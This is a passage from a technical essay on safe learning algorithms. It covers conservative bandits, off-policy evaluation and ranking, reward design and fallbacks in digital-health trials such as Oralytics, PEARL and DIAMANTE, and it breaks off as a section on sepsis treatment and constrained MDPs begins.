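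If all visitors were alike and x were simply 1, the bonus for an article with n past views would be β/√(n + 1). With β = 0.3, an article with a predicted click rate of 5% after 9,999 views scores 0.053. A newer article with a predicted click rate of 4% after 399 views scores 0.055, so LinUCB shows the newer one. A second version of LinUCB adds coefficients that all articles share, so that clicks on one political story help predict clicks on the next.

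Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on recorded traffic. For a week in May 2009, Yahoo showed a random sample of visitors a randomly chosen article, which produced about 36 million records. The test, known as replay, goes through the records in order and runs the algorithm on each one. If the algorithm chooses the article the visitor saw, it receives the result and learns from it. Otherwise the test discards the record. With 20 articles in the pool, about one record in 20 would match, leaving 1.8 million. Because the original choice was random, the matching visitors are a fair sample, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate the algorithm would have achieved live. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) later compared replay estimates with live tests at Yahoo and found them accurate.

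The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice. The algorithm explores on "learning" visitors. It shows "deployment" visitors the article with the highest current estimated click rate, and on a real site they would be the large majority. The ε-greedy method explores by showing a random article to a fixed share of the learning visitors.

| Method | Uses visitor's features | Deployment | Learning | Deployment, with 1% of the data |
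|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, separate model per article | Yes | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | Yes | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, with shared coefficients | Yes | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

The best-known result is LinUCB's 12.5% gain over plain ε-greedy (1.795 against 1.596). Most of this gain comes from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same features gains 10.8%. The confidence bounds matter more for visitors used for learning, who clicked 26% more often under LinUCB than under ε-greedy with the same features. The bounds also matter when data are scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB with shared coefficients beat plain ε-greedy by 20%.

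Showing visitors random articles was acceptable because editors had already approved every article, so the worst outcome was that a visitor saw a dull headline. A hospital could not get such clean data by choosing doses at random from the full range.

Later research kept the one-step model and extended it. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, describes contextual bandits as among the most widely used forms of reinforcement learning in user-facing products, partly because they can learn from existing logs. The action is now often a whole ranked list, and the logs usually come from the system already in use, which rarely chooses at random. Clicks depend heavily on where an item appeared, so a learner that doesn't correct for position can overestimate the popularity of prominently placed items. Researchers have also replaced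 linear models with neural networks and added guarantees for the early period when the learner has little data.

### Earning room to experiment

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point while it looks for a better website. It could test alternatives on 10% of its traffic, but then it would have to decide when to stop, and stopping early might miss the best option. Their limit instead applies to the running total. If μ₀ is the average reward of the current system and μ(a_s) that of the action in round s, the learner must satisfy

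μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t in every round t,

where α is the tolerated loss, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the learner's room for experiments. The learner doesn't know the averages for new actions, so it uses their lower confidence bounds. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the action that ordinary UCB would take and checks whether the pessimistic total would stay above the limit. If so, it takes that action, and otherwise it uses the current system.

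Suppose the current system gets clicks on 10% of views, and the learner must average at least 0.09 clicks per view. Each view that the learner leaves to the current system adds 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 clicks to its margin above that minimum. Showing a new article uses up 0.09 clicks of the margin in the worst case, when nobody clicks on it. The learner therefore has to leave nine views to the current system for each time it shows a new article.

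The algorithm mixes ordinary views and views of the new article from the start, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in blocks. After 10,000 ordinary views, the learner has 100 clicks of room, and 1,000 views of the new article can use up at most 90. Suppose 120 of those 1,000 visitors click. The article's estimated click rate is then 12% ± 2.1% (two standard errors), so its lower bound is 9.9%. When the learner recalculates the total with this bound, the 1,000 views count as adding about 9 clicks of room instead of using up 90, and the room rises to about 109. From then on, every view of the new article adds room too, and the learner no longer needs the old system.

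If only 40 visitors had clicked, the upper bound would be about 5%, and the learner would drop the article. The site would have lost 60 clicks out of an expected 1,100, or 5.5%, which is within the limit.

This protection costs less than one might expect. With K new actions and n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is about

√(Kn) + K/(αμ₀),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual regret of a bandit, and the second is the price of the limit. For 10 new articles, a million views and the click rates above, the terms are about 3,200 and 1,000. A cruder method uses only the current system until it has enough room to cover every loss that ordinary UCB might cause. That multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 100 here. Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must pay a price of about K/(αμ₀) on some problem, even if the limit applies only at the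 end of the run.

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the idea to contexts, with rewards that are linear in known features. They prove that their learner falls back on the current system only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the extra regret from the limit doesn't grow with time. But their upper bound on that number is about 470 million rounds with four features, a baseline reward of 0.5, α = 0.1 and ordinary values for the other constants. The results were more encouraging in simulations with 100 actions, each with four features, where the tenth-best action served as the current system. When α was small, an unrestricted learner broke the limit in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds. The conservative learner never broke it, and within 40,000 rounds its regret was approaching the unrestricted learner's.

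*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models such as neural networks by building on SquareCB, which doesn't need confidence bounds. Before each experiment, the learner adds up its predicted costs, adds an allowance for prediction error, and checks the total against the limit. After 10,000 experimental rounds with a fairly accurate model, the allowance is about 6,000 units of cost. A learner with a baseline cost of 0.5 and α = 0.1 needs about 120,000 rounds to build up that much room under the limit. In tests on real datasets, the paper's algorithms had lower regret than earlier conservative methods and stayed within the limit.

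Deb and colleagues state the limit in terms of cost, which must not exceed 1 + α times the baseline's. This can greatly change how much protection the limit gives. If the cost is 1 for each visitor who doesn't click, the current system, with its 10% click rate, has an average cost of 0.90. With α = 0.1 the limit is 0.99, which allows the click rate to fall to 1%. To guarantee a click rate of at least 9%, the designer would have to set α to about 0.011.

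All of these limits apply to expected rewards, so the actual number of clicks can fall short by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead limits the rewards that the learner actually receives, for uses such as healthcare and investment. This kind of limit only makes sense if the baseline's own results are fairly steady. In the news example, the current system alone would get fewer than 90 clicks from 1,000 views about 13% of the time. An owner who can absorb some early losses may prefer to grant a fixed reserve at the start, as in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026). A reserve of nine clicks would allow 100 experimental views straight away.

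### Judging a new policy from old records

A conservative bandit still has to experiment on visitors. An alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data that the old one collected. Replay is a special case in which the old policy chose every article equally often. When it favoured some articles, inverse-propensity weighting corrects for that by giving more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often. With N records of a context x, an action a and a reward r, the estimate for a new policy π is

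V̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r,

where π₀(a|x) is the probability, or propensity, with which the old policy chose that action.

Suppose the old policy showed article A to 80% of visitors and article B to 20%, and the new policy would always show B. Among 1,000 records, 200 visitors saw B and 20 of them clicked. Each record of B has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each record of A has a weight of zero, so the estimated click rate is 20 × 5/1,000 = 10%, which matches the click rate among the visitors who saw B.

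The estimate gets worse as the old policy's choices become more one-sided. If the old policy had shown B to one visitor in 1,000, the records would contain about one view of B with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would be either 0% or 100%. If it had never shown B, the estimate would be zero however popular B was. The old policy must therefore have tried every action the new one might take. The propensities must also be correct, which they won't be if people made the past choices for reasons nobody recorded.

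Doubly robust estimation adds a prediction model. It starts with the model's prediction for the new policy and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/N) × Σ { r̂(x, π) + [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × (r − r̂(x, a)) }.

Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted reward of action a, and r̂(x, π) is the average prediction for the actions that π would take. If the model predicts a click rate of 8% for article B, that amounts to 16 clicks from the 200 visitors who saw B. The records contain 20 clicks, 4 more than predicted, so the correction is 4 × 5/1,000, or 2 percentage points, and the estimate is again 10%.

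The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. Its random error is also usually smaller, because the large weights multiply only the model's errors. But if the old policy never showed B, there is no data to correct the model's prediction for B, so the estimate is just that prediction.

### Why sequences need so much more data

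For a sequence of linked decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight is 2 for one decision and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always takes the same one. Out of 10,000 records of a single decision, about 5,000 match the new policy. Out of 10,000 records of ten decisions each, only about ten match it at every step, and the rest have a weight of zero. If the new policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is about 0.9 percentage points for one decision and 23 for ten. The designer would need nearly 7 million ten-decision records to match the accuracy of the one-decision estimate.

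A prediction model can reduce this error too, but it now has to predict the total reward from the rest of the sequence, which is much harder than predicting one click. The designer could also treat the ten decisions as separate, which keeps every weight at 2, but this only estimates how well the new policy would do in the situations that the old policy created. The new policy might create worse ones.

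In a bandit with a baseline limit, every round with the current system adds to the room for experiments. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in a sequential problem, using the current system may not add room immediately. For example, if a week of poor recommendations has made readers visit less often, the current system will at first earn less than it used to.

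### Rankings that stay close to the old one

Ranked lists cause the same difficulty within a single decision. Twenty articles can fill five places in about 1.9 million ways, so the old system will have shown most lists never or hardly ever, and weights for whole lists are useless. Researchers who learn rankings from logs instead weight each article by its exposure, which is the probability that a reader looks at it. They assume that

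P(click) = P(reader looks at that position) × P(article is relevant).

In Gupta's simulations, the chance that a reader looks at position k is 1/k² for the first five positions. An article in fifth place therefore gets 4% of the attention it would get in first place. If the new policy moves it from fifth place to first, each of its past clicks has a weight of 25. With few records, a single lucky click can push an article to the top, which may make the new ranking worse than the old one.

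In work first published in 2023, Gupta and two co-authors subtract a penalty for this risk. Their method chooses the policy with the highest value of

estimated clicks − √[(Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D],

where N is the number of records, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and Z is the total exposure of a list, about 1.46 here. D measures how differently the new and old policies spread exposure over the articles. It equals 1 if they spread it identically, and grows as they diverge. With few records the penalty dominates and the new ranking stays close to the old one. As records accumulate the penalty shrinks, and the method behaves like ordinary inverse-propensity weighting.

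Gupta tested this on three large public datasets of search results, in which human judges had rated each document's relevance. A ranking model trained on 3% of the ratings served as the old system, and simulated readers clicked on its results. The table shows average NDCG scores over ten runs. NDCG is a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top positions.

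| Dataset | Old system | Weighting alone, 400 records | With penalty, 400 records | With penalty, 1 billion records | Records needed to match the old system, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 1,100 and 125 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.480 | 10,000 and 350 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 11,000 and 400 |

With the penalty, the method needed 89% to 97% fewer records to match the old system, with no measurable loss of quality in the long run. With fewer than a few hundred records, the new ranking was still worse than the old one. Gupta attributes this to the method having to estimate the old system's propensities from the same logs.

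The inequality behind Gupta's result gives a lower bound on the new policy's true quality. This is weaker than the guarantee Gupta describes, that the new policy is at least as good as the old one, because the bound lies below the true value even for the old policy. With δ = 5%, that gap is about 0.48 after 400 records, on a scale where the best possible value is 1, and it falls to 0.01 only after about a million records. The good results with 400 records therefore come from the penalty, which in practice keeps the new ranking close to the old one. The proof also assumes that readers click according to the formula, as the simulated readers did.

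Real readers may not click the way the previous method assumes, so Gupta developed another, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), which makes no assumption about clicks. It limits how much credit the learner can get for moving an article. Suppose the limit is 15% and an article was in eighth place. In the usual scoring formula, moving it to sixth place increases its weight by 13%. Moving it to fifth would increase its weight by 23%, but the learner gets credit for only 15%, and would get no more for first place. The learner therefore has little reason to move the article above sixth place, regardless of the click data. In tests with deliberately misleading clicks, PRPO prevented any notable drop in quality, while other methods failed to.

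Gupta proves that a designer can set the limits on credit so that the new ranking's quality differs from the old one's by as little as desired. Tight limits rule out large improvements as well as large losses. Gupta therefore suggests loosening them as data accumulate, but this gradually removes the unconditional protection. If the clicks are still misleading after a million records, the loosened limits no longer prevent them from making the ranking worse.

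### Harm that the comparison misses

A baseline limit doesn't prevent a new system from repeating the baseline's faults. If the current system promotes false health stories because people click on them, a new system that promotes them equally often satisfies every limit described here. Methods that keep the new policy close to the old one may make those faults harder to remove. The owner could define the reward differently, for example by subtracting points for false stories, but would then need a record of which stories were false. An absolute limit on harm, like the toxicity limit in dose-finding, doesn't depend on how much harm the current system does.

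The comparison also averages over all readers, so it can hide harm to a minority, as the clinic's average limit did. If a new policy raises the click rate from 10% to 11% for 90% of readers and halves it to 5% for the rest, the average rises to 10.4% and the policy passes. The owner could set a separate baseline limit for each group, but the system would then have to build up enough clicks above each group's limit before it could experiment on that group. In a group with a tenth of the traffic, this margin grows a tenth as fast, so the smallest groups would wait longest for improvements. The owner would also have to know in advance which groups to protect.

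Finally, these methods assume that today's article doesn't affect what the reader wants tomorrow. Li and colleagues note that interests change over time and suggest taking that into account, but a recommender may itself cause some of the change. If sensational headlines gradually make readers want more of them, each choice can look like an improvement on the baseline when judged by its own clicks. The owner can't detect this from logs that treat each visit as a separate record. They would have to follow the same readers over time and compare those who were served by different policies for weeks or months.

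## Timing health messages when today's message affects tomorrow's response

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. An electric toothbrush records how they brush, and an hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decides whether to send them a prompt. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the early messages, which included feedback on past brushing, educational facts, and chances to win a gift for themselves or a charity. Each decision may affect later ones, because the same person goes through 140 of them in ten weeks and a prompt that helps today may make tomorrow's easier to ignore.

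### Why repeated prompts break the bandit assumption

A trial that gives each participant one treatment can satisfy the bandit assumption that actions don't affect later contexts. Oralytics violates this assumption by definition because its context includes a weighted average of how often the person received a prompt at the last 14 decisions, which makes today's action part of tomorrow's context.

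Recent decisions get more weight in this average, and the latest one counts for 11%. Suppose a person's average is 45%, and the oldest decision in the window was not to send a prompt. Sending a prompt now raises the average to about 53%, and not sending one lowers it to about 42%. The context also includes recent brushing, which prompts are meant to change.

The designers worry most about habituation, where people stop noticing prompts, and about burden, where prompts annoy them. Gazi and colleagues point out that a badly timed intervention can lead someone to remove the app. Suppose 100 decisions remain and the app adds an average of 5 seconds of good brushing at each, so that deleting it would lose 500 seconds. A prompt that adds 5 seconds today is then not worth sending if it raises the chance of deletion by more than one percentage point, but an ordinary bandit learner counts only the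 5 seconds.

### Charging each prompt for its later effects

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, kept a bandit algorithm and changed its reward. They measure brushing quality as

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the time spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 gives the algorithm no reason to encourage over-brushing. The algorithm learns from a different number,

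R = Q − C,

where C is a penalty that stands in for the later effects of a prompt. It is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. For a prompt, it depends on how many prompts the person has had recently and how well they have been brushing. The table uses the values that the team planned in 2022, in seconds of brushing.

| Recent prompts (weighted average) | Recent brushing above 111 seconds | Recent brushing of 111 seconds or less |
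|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Above 80% | 200 | 100 |

Good brushers have a lower threshold because the team expected them to find prompts annoying sooner.

Suppose a good brusher's recent average is 60%, and the algorithm estimates that a prompt would add 8 seconds of brushing, with a standard error of 6. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send the prompt with probability 91%, which is the probability that the gain is above zero. With the penalty, the gain has to exceed 100 seconds, so the probability of sending the prompt is practically zero. If the same person's recent average were 40%, there would be no penalty and the probability of sending it would still be 91%.

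Trella and colleagues derive the penalty's role from Bellman's recursion. In an MDP, and leaving out discounting, a prompt is the right choice when

E[Q | prompt] − E[Q | no prompt] > E[V*(next state) | no prompt] − E[V*(next state) | prompt],

where V* is the best achievable total from the next state onwards. The left side is the immediate gain, and the right side is the future brushing that the prompt costs. A bandit sets the right side to zero, while Oralytics sets it to C.

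They call this a crude proxy, and the example of the 45% average shows one reason. For a good brusher, the prompt that raises the average to 53% carries no penalty, but it makes the next prompt carry a penalty of 100. A learner that planned ahead would take that into account. The true future loss also depends on how much time is left. When only ten decisions remain, deleting the app loses 50 seconds instead of 500, but the penalty stays the same.

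The penalty is also less abrupt in practice than the table suggests. Because the algorithm fits a linear model to R, the estimated benefit of sending a prompt falls gradually as prompts accumulate, rather than dropping suddenly at 50%. This also lowers the estimate for some people below the threshold.

To choose the size of the penalty, the team simulated trials with 72 people. They based the simulated brushing on records from 13 people in an earlier study. Nobody in that study had received prompts, so the team had to assume how prompts would affect brushing. In the simulation, once a person passed the thresholds in the table, prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect for at least a week. In all three versions, an algorithm with no penalty did worst, both on average and for people in the lowest quarter.

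This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the simulated people became habituated at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. The result shows that a penalty helps if the designers' assumptions about habituation are correct, but it cannot test those assumptions. When prompts lost only 20% of their effect, the best extra penalty for good brushers was zero.

### Why the designers did not use a full MDP

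Trella and colleagues expected to have too little data to learn how prompts change a person's later states. Brushing varies a lot, and in the later trial nearly half of all decision times had no recorded brushing. The deployed algorithm used an assumed standard deviation of about 62 seconds for random variation. If one person receives a prompt at 70 decisions and none at the other 70, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 10 seconds, which could easily hide a useful gain.

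Pooling data from 72 people reduces the standard error to about 1.2 seconds, if they all respond alike. Oralytics therefore uses one model for everybody. Delayed effects are much harder to estimate, since they may be small, spread over many days and mixed with the effects of later prompts. The test for bandit structure described earlier would be limited by the same shortage of data. Trella and colleagues also cite the finding that a short planning horizon protects against overfitting. A penalty that is somewhat wrong leads mainly to wasted or missed prompts, so using one as a shortcut is easier to accept here than in acute treatment.

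The second consideration was stability. Researchers must register a US government-funded clinical trial in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. Changing the algorithm midway makes the results hard to interpret, so it has to run for months without repairs. Bayesian linear regression has an exact formula for each update, whereas more complex methods can fail to converge.

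The third was the analysis after the trial. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) prove that with some common bandit algorithms, identical trials can reach opposite conclusions, however many people take part. For example, if prompts make no difference, the probability of sending one under Thompson sampling doesn't settle as data accumulate. It might be 10% in one trial and 90% in another by chance, and a pooled algorithm applies that probability to everyone in the trial. If people's responses change over time, or the analyst's model is too simple, the two trials can produce different estimates of the same effect.

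Oralytics therefore uses a smooth curve to set the probability of sending a prompt according to the estimated size of the benefit, not just whether prompting is better. If the true benefit is zero, the probabilities in repeated trials then approach the same value as each trial collects more data.

### The deployed trial

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with ten people in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how the algorithm behaved. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its model using the data collected so far from all participants. By the main trial, the team had also added whether the person had opened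 the app the day before to the algorithm's context.

They looked for signs of learning in 16 kinds of situation. For each one, they compared the benefit that the algorithm predicted in the real trial with its predictions in 500 simulated trials where prompts had no benefit in that situation. They highlight three results:

- In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, the algorithm learned that prompts were effective.
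- In the morning, for people who had brushed fairly well, had received more prompts and had opened the app, it learned that prompts were ineffective.
- In the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, had received more prompts and had not opened the app, it also seemed to learn that prompts were effective, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

The last result is a warning against treating a plot of the algorithm's rising estimates as evidence that it had learned something. The predicted benefit includes the stand-in for later effects, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt made that day's brushing worse.

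Trella and colleagues also used the trial data to simulate a version with a separate model for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the pooled version and 69.4 seconds with separate models, a difference unlikely to matter for dental health. Among people in the lowest quarter, the two versions were practically equal.

None of these results shows that Oralytics improves dental health. Every participant used the same algorithm, and Trella and colleagues leave the main health analysis to separate work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the next trial, planned to start in spring 2025, would randomly assign people to standard dental care with or without the app and compare their dental health at the end.

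### Other stand-ins for what matters

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity. Its algorithm is a modified Thompson sampling bandit with a term for the delayed effects of each message. According to Trella and colleagues, this term depends only on earlier messages, whereas the one in Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, also depends on how well the person has been brushing. Suppose two people have each received prompts at 60% of recent decisions, but only one brushes well. The HeartSteps approach gives both the same penalty for delayed effects, while Oralytics applies a penalty only for the person who brushes well. Unlike the HeartSteps designers, the Oralytics team also put the term into the reward and tested it in simulations with delayed effects.

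*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), by Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, who worked on both apps, describes a cycle in which each deployment provides data for the next version of the design. Phones, sensors and participants change between trials, so a delayed-effect term that suited one trial may not suit another.

A reward can also stand in for the behaviour the designers want. LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, a contextual bandit decides whether to send a notification. No sensor can detect whether the person then chooses low-salt food, so the reward is 1 if they open the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

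Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm then records a failure each time they shop well without opening the app, and may send fewer reminders than would be useful. The team accepted this because fewer messages also mean less burden. A delayed-effect term for app use would not solve the problem, since the reward would still count app use instead of healthy shopping.

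### Randomised trials

Three trials have compared a learning algorithm with simpler ways of choosing messages. Google's PEARL trial sent exercise messages (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). The StayWell trial sent mental-health tips (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025, *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*). The DIAMANTE trial encouraged people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*).

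| | PEARL | StayWell | DIAMANTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 7,711 | 1,121 | 168 |
| Length | 60 days | 60 days | 24 weeks |
| Algorithm | Contextual bandit (ε-greedy) | Separate linear regression for each person | Contextual bandit (Thompson sampling) |
| What it optimises | Steps in the next 24 hours | Mood rating | Steps in the coming day |
| Other groups | No messages; random messages; messages based on a survey | Random tips; mood questions only | Random messages; weekly mood question only |
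| Learning algorithm against random messages | 147 more steps a day in month 2, not significant | Depression score fell by 0.64 points more, no significant difference between groups | Daily steps rose by 606 against 59 over the trial, significant |

PEARL provides the strongest evidence because of its size, although it analysed only 57% of the 13,463 people enrolled. In the first month, relative to their starting levels, people in the algorithm's group walked 296 more steps a day than those who received no messages and 218 more than those who received random ones. In the second month, these differences were 210 and 147. None of the four second-month comparisons that Lee and colleagues had chosen as their main test was statistically significant. The difference of 210 steps was significant, but it wasn't one of the four. The 95% confidence interval for the second-month comparison with random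 messages runs from about −15 to 309 steps, which is consistent with either no benefit or a worthwhile one.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrank because the reward covers only the next 24 hours and so does not reward the algorithm for keeping people engaged. That is plausible, but their analysis of the daily data found no significant decline relative to the group without messages. PEARL also sent one message every day in all three message groups, so its algorithm could choose the topic and the time but could not learn to withhold a message.

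The description of PEARL's algorithm is also unclear about how many messages it chose at random. The share was 70% to 80% by the printed definition, but a remark beside the definition implies 20% to 30%. If the higher figure is correct, most people in the algorithm's group received largely random messages, and the trial may have understated how effective the learned policy could be.

In DIAMANTE, the estimated daily step count rose by 19% over 24 weeks in the algorithm's group, compared with 1.6% in the random-message group and 3.9% in the control group. But the algorithm's group started lower, rising from about 3,200 steps a day to 3,800, while the random-message group went from 3,700 to 3,760 and the control group from 3,480 to 3,620. Some of the faster rise may therefore be a return to normal after an unusually low start. The statistical model also gives each person their own starting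 level but assumes the same trend for everyone in a group, which probably makes the trends look more certain than they are. The trial had planned for 276 participants. Among those recruited online, the groups' trends did not differ significantly.

The algorithm in DIAMANTE also sent more messages than the random method. It withheld the motivational message on 9% of occasions, compared with 24% under random choice, and the step-count feedback on 6%, compared with 20%. The extra messages could explain part of the gain, whether or not the algorithm chose better ones. One would also expect a bandit that optimises only the coming day's steps to send more messages.

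In StayWell, depression scores fell by 3.1 points on a 24-point scale in the algorithm's group, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with mood questions alone. All three groups received the daily mood question, and answering it may itself have helped. The algorithm also had little data to learn from, because it used only each person's own data and 60 days allow about three tries of each combination of tip category and time of day. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues found a benefit over random tips among people with mild symptoms, but only in one of several analyses that they added after seeing the main results. Their algorithm resembles a bandit in that it predicts mood from the current context and the chosen message, but they don't call it one or explain how it explored.

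All three trials compare learning with not learning, and none compares a bandit with an MDP, so they cannot show whether planning ahead would have done better. A trial could test this by using a bandit to choose messages for one group and an MDP algorithm for the other, with the same available messages and context in both. A trial of Oralytics with and without the penalty would be a simpler first step, since the two groups would differ only in how the algorithm accounts for later effects.

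### Limits on prompting

Simple rules are the main protection against too many messages. Oralytics can send at most two prompts a day, and PEARL can send one. People in StayWell and DIAMANTE could stop the messages by replying "STOP", and 54 people in StayWell did. The early Oralytics design also made it very unlikely that anyone would receive the same message twice.

Oralytics imposes a fixed penalty on prompting, but the algorithm can still exceed the 80% threshold if the predicted benefit is large enough or it hasn't yet learned the penalty. The penalty is therefore not a limit in the sense used for drug doses or controllers. A designer who wanted a firm limit could forbid more than ten prompts in any seven days. The number of prompts left would then link the decisions further, as the remaining budget does in the clinic example.

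Designers also limit the randomisation probabilities. In its 2022 simulations, the Oralytics team kept the probability of a prompt between 10% and 90%, so that analysts could later compare outcomes with and without a prompt in every kind of situation. Over 140 decisions, someone whom prompts only annoy would still receive at least 14 on average, and someone who always benefits would miss at least 14 on average. This does little harm when the prompts are toothbrushing reminders, but the same bounds would be unacceptable if one of the actions were dangerous.

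### When the software fails

A fault in a learning system can affect more than the messages it sends that day. The algorithm learns from the results, and in a pooled system, bad data from one participant can change the decisions for everyone. The Oralytics team therefore set three fallback rules in advance:

1. If a phone can't get a new schedule of prompts, it follows the last one it received.
2. If the system can't calculate a schedule, it decides on each prompt with a probability of 50%.
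3. If data are missing or malformed, the system stores them but doesn't learn from them.

The first rule works because each morning the system calculates a schedule for the next 70 days instead of a single decision. Trella and colleagues report that all three rules were used. The algorithm's server went down on two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. Their phones continued with older schedules. Database errors on three days, including one when the server was also down, affected seven people in total, who received prompts at random. The system also failed to obtain app data on eight days, for one person each day.

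The first rule has a weakness because a phone fetches the new schedule only when its owner opens the app. Somebody who hasn't opened it for a week receives prompts based on week-old information, so the algorithm adapts least to the people who are losing interest. The rules also didn't prevent the trial's largest loss of data. Because of an engineering fault, the records of seven of the 79 participants were saved incorrectly, and the team had to leave them out of its analysis.

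Ghosh and colleagues describe further failures in three apps. Some Oralytics toothbrushes lost data permanently because they had no storage of their own and couldn't connect to the internet. In one HeartSteps deployment, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates instead. The system later overwrote those estimates with the true counts, so nobody could reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. In a pilot of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults use less cannabis, the algorithm and the rest of the system shared one computer, ran short of memory and crashed. A bug also made the MiWaves algorithm use the wrong time of day. The team corrected the bug during the study and recorded which version of the algorithm had made each decision.

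In StayWell, a coding error kept 97 people in the algorithm's group from receiving the messages the algorithm was supposed to choose. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues removed them from the analysis. This makes the comparison less reliable, because they removed people from only one of the three groups.

StayWell also needed a safeguard separate from its learning algorithm, because participants might be in danger. The system searched their replies for words such as "kill", "die" and "hurt", and staff reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of 20 alerts, 19 were false alarms, set off by words such as "skills" and "San Diego". The other came from a participant who wrote about dying. The lead researcher contacted them, confirmed that they were safe and sent them details of crisis services. The algorithm's data would have been a poor substitute for this check, because it included only a mood rating from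 1 to 9, and people in the algorithm's group did not answer about a quarter of the requests for a rating.

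## Treating sepsis, where doses that are safe singly can add up to harm

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They adjust both for days, and each dose changes the patient's condition before they choose the next one.

Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and cause respiratory failure. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that up to two thirds of sepsis patients develop fluid overload. Limiting each dose doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the total. A mistake in intensive care may also be impossible to undo, which makes it more serious than the opportunity wasted by a badly timed toothbrushing prompt.

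### Using up the allowance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient can safely receive at most 3 litres of fluid in 24 hours, and a doctor chooses a dose every four hours. Any single dose of up to 0.75 litres looks safe. A one-step rule that checks only the current dose could allow six doses of 0.75 litres, for a total of 4.5 litres.

A designer can fix this by adding the running total to the context and forbidding any dose that would take it above 3 litres. The rule then respects the limit, but it can still use up the whole allowance on the first four doses. Suppose each of those doses brings one point of benefit, and there is a 30% chance that the patient's blood pressure collapses near the end of the day, when a dose would bring ten points. The one-step rule earns four points and has nothing left for a collapse. A planner compares two uses of the fourth dose:

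give it now: 1 + 0 = 1

keep it back: 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

The planner holds the dose back, for an expected total of six points. Seven in ten patients never need the reserved dose, and each of them loses one point. Holding it back is better whenever the chance of a collapse is above 10%, so the planner needs a reasonable estimate of that chance. The one-step rule does not use this estimate, because its objective gives no value to unused fluid.

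The designer could instead penalize each dose for its later effects, as Oralytics does with prompts. A three-point penalty on the fourth dose would produce the right decision here. But the right penalty depends on the time left, the fluid left and the patient's condition, and calculating it for every combination amounts to solving the planning problem.

### Limiting the whole course of treatment

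A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with a limit on expected total cost. Each action has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), and the task is to find the policy that maximises

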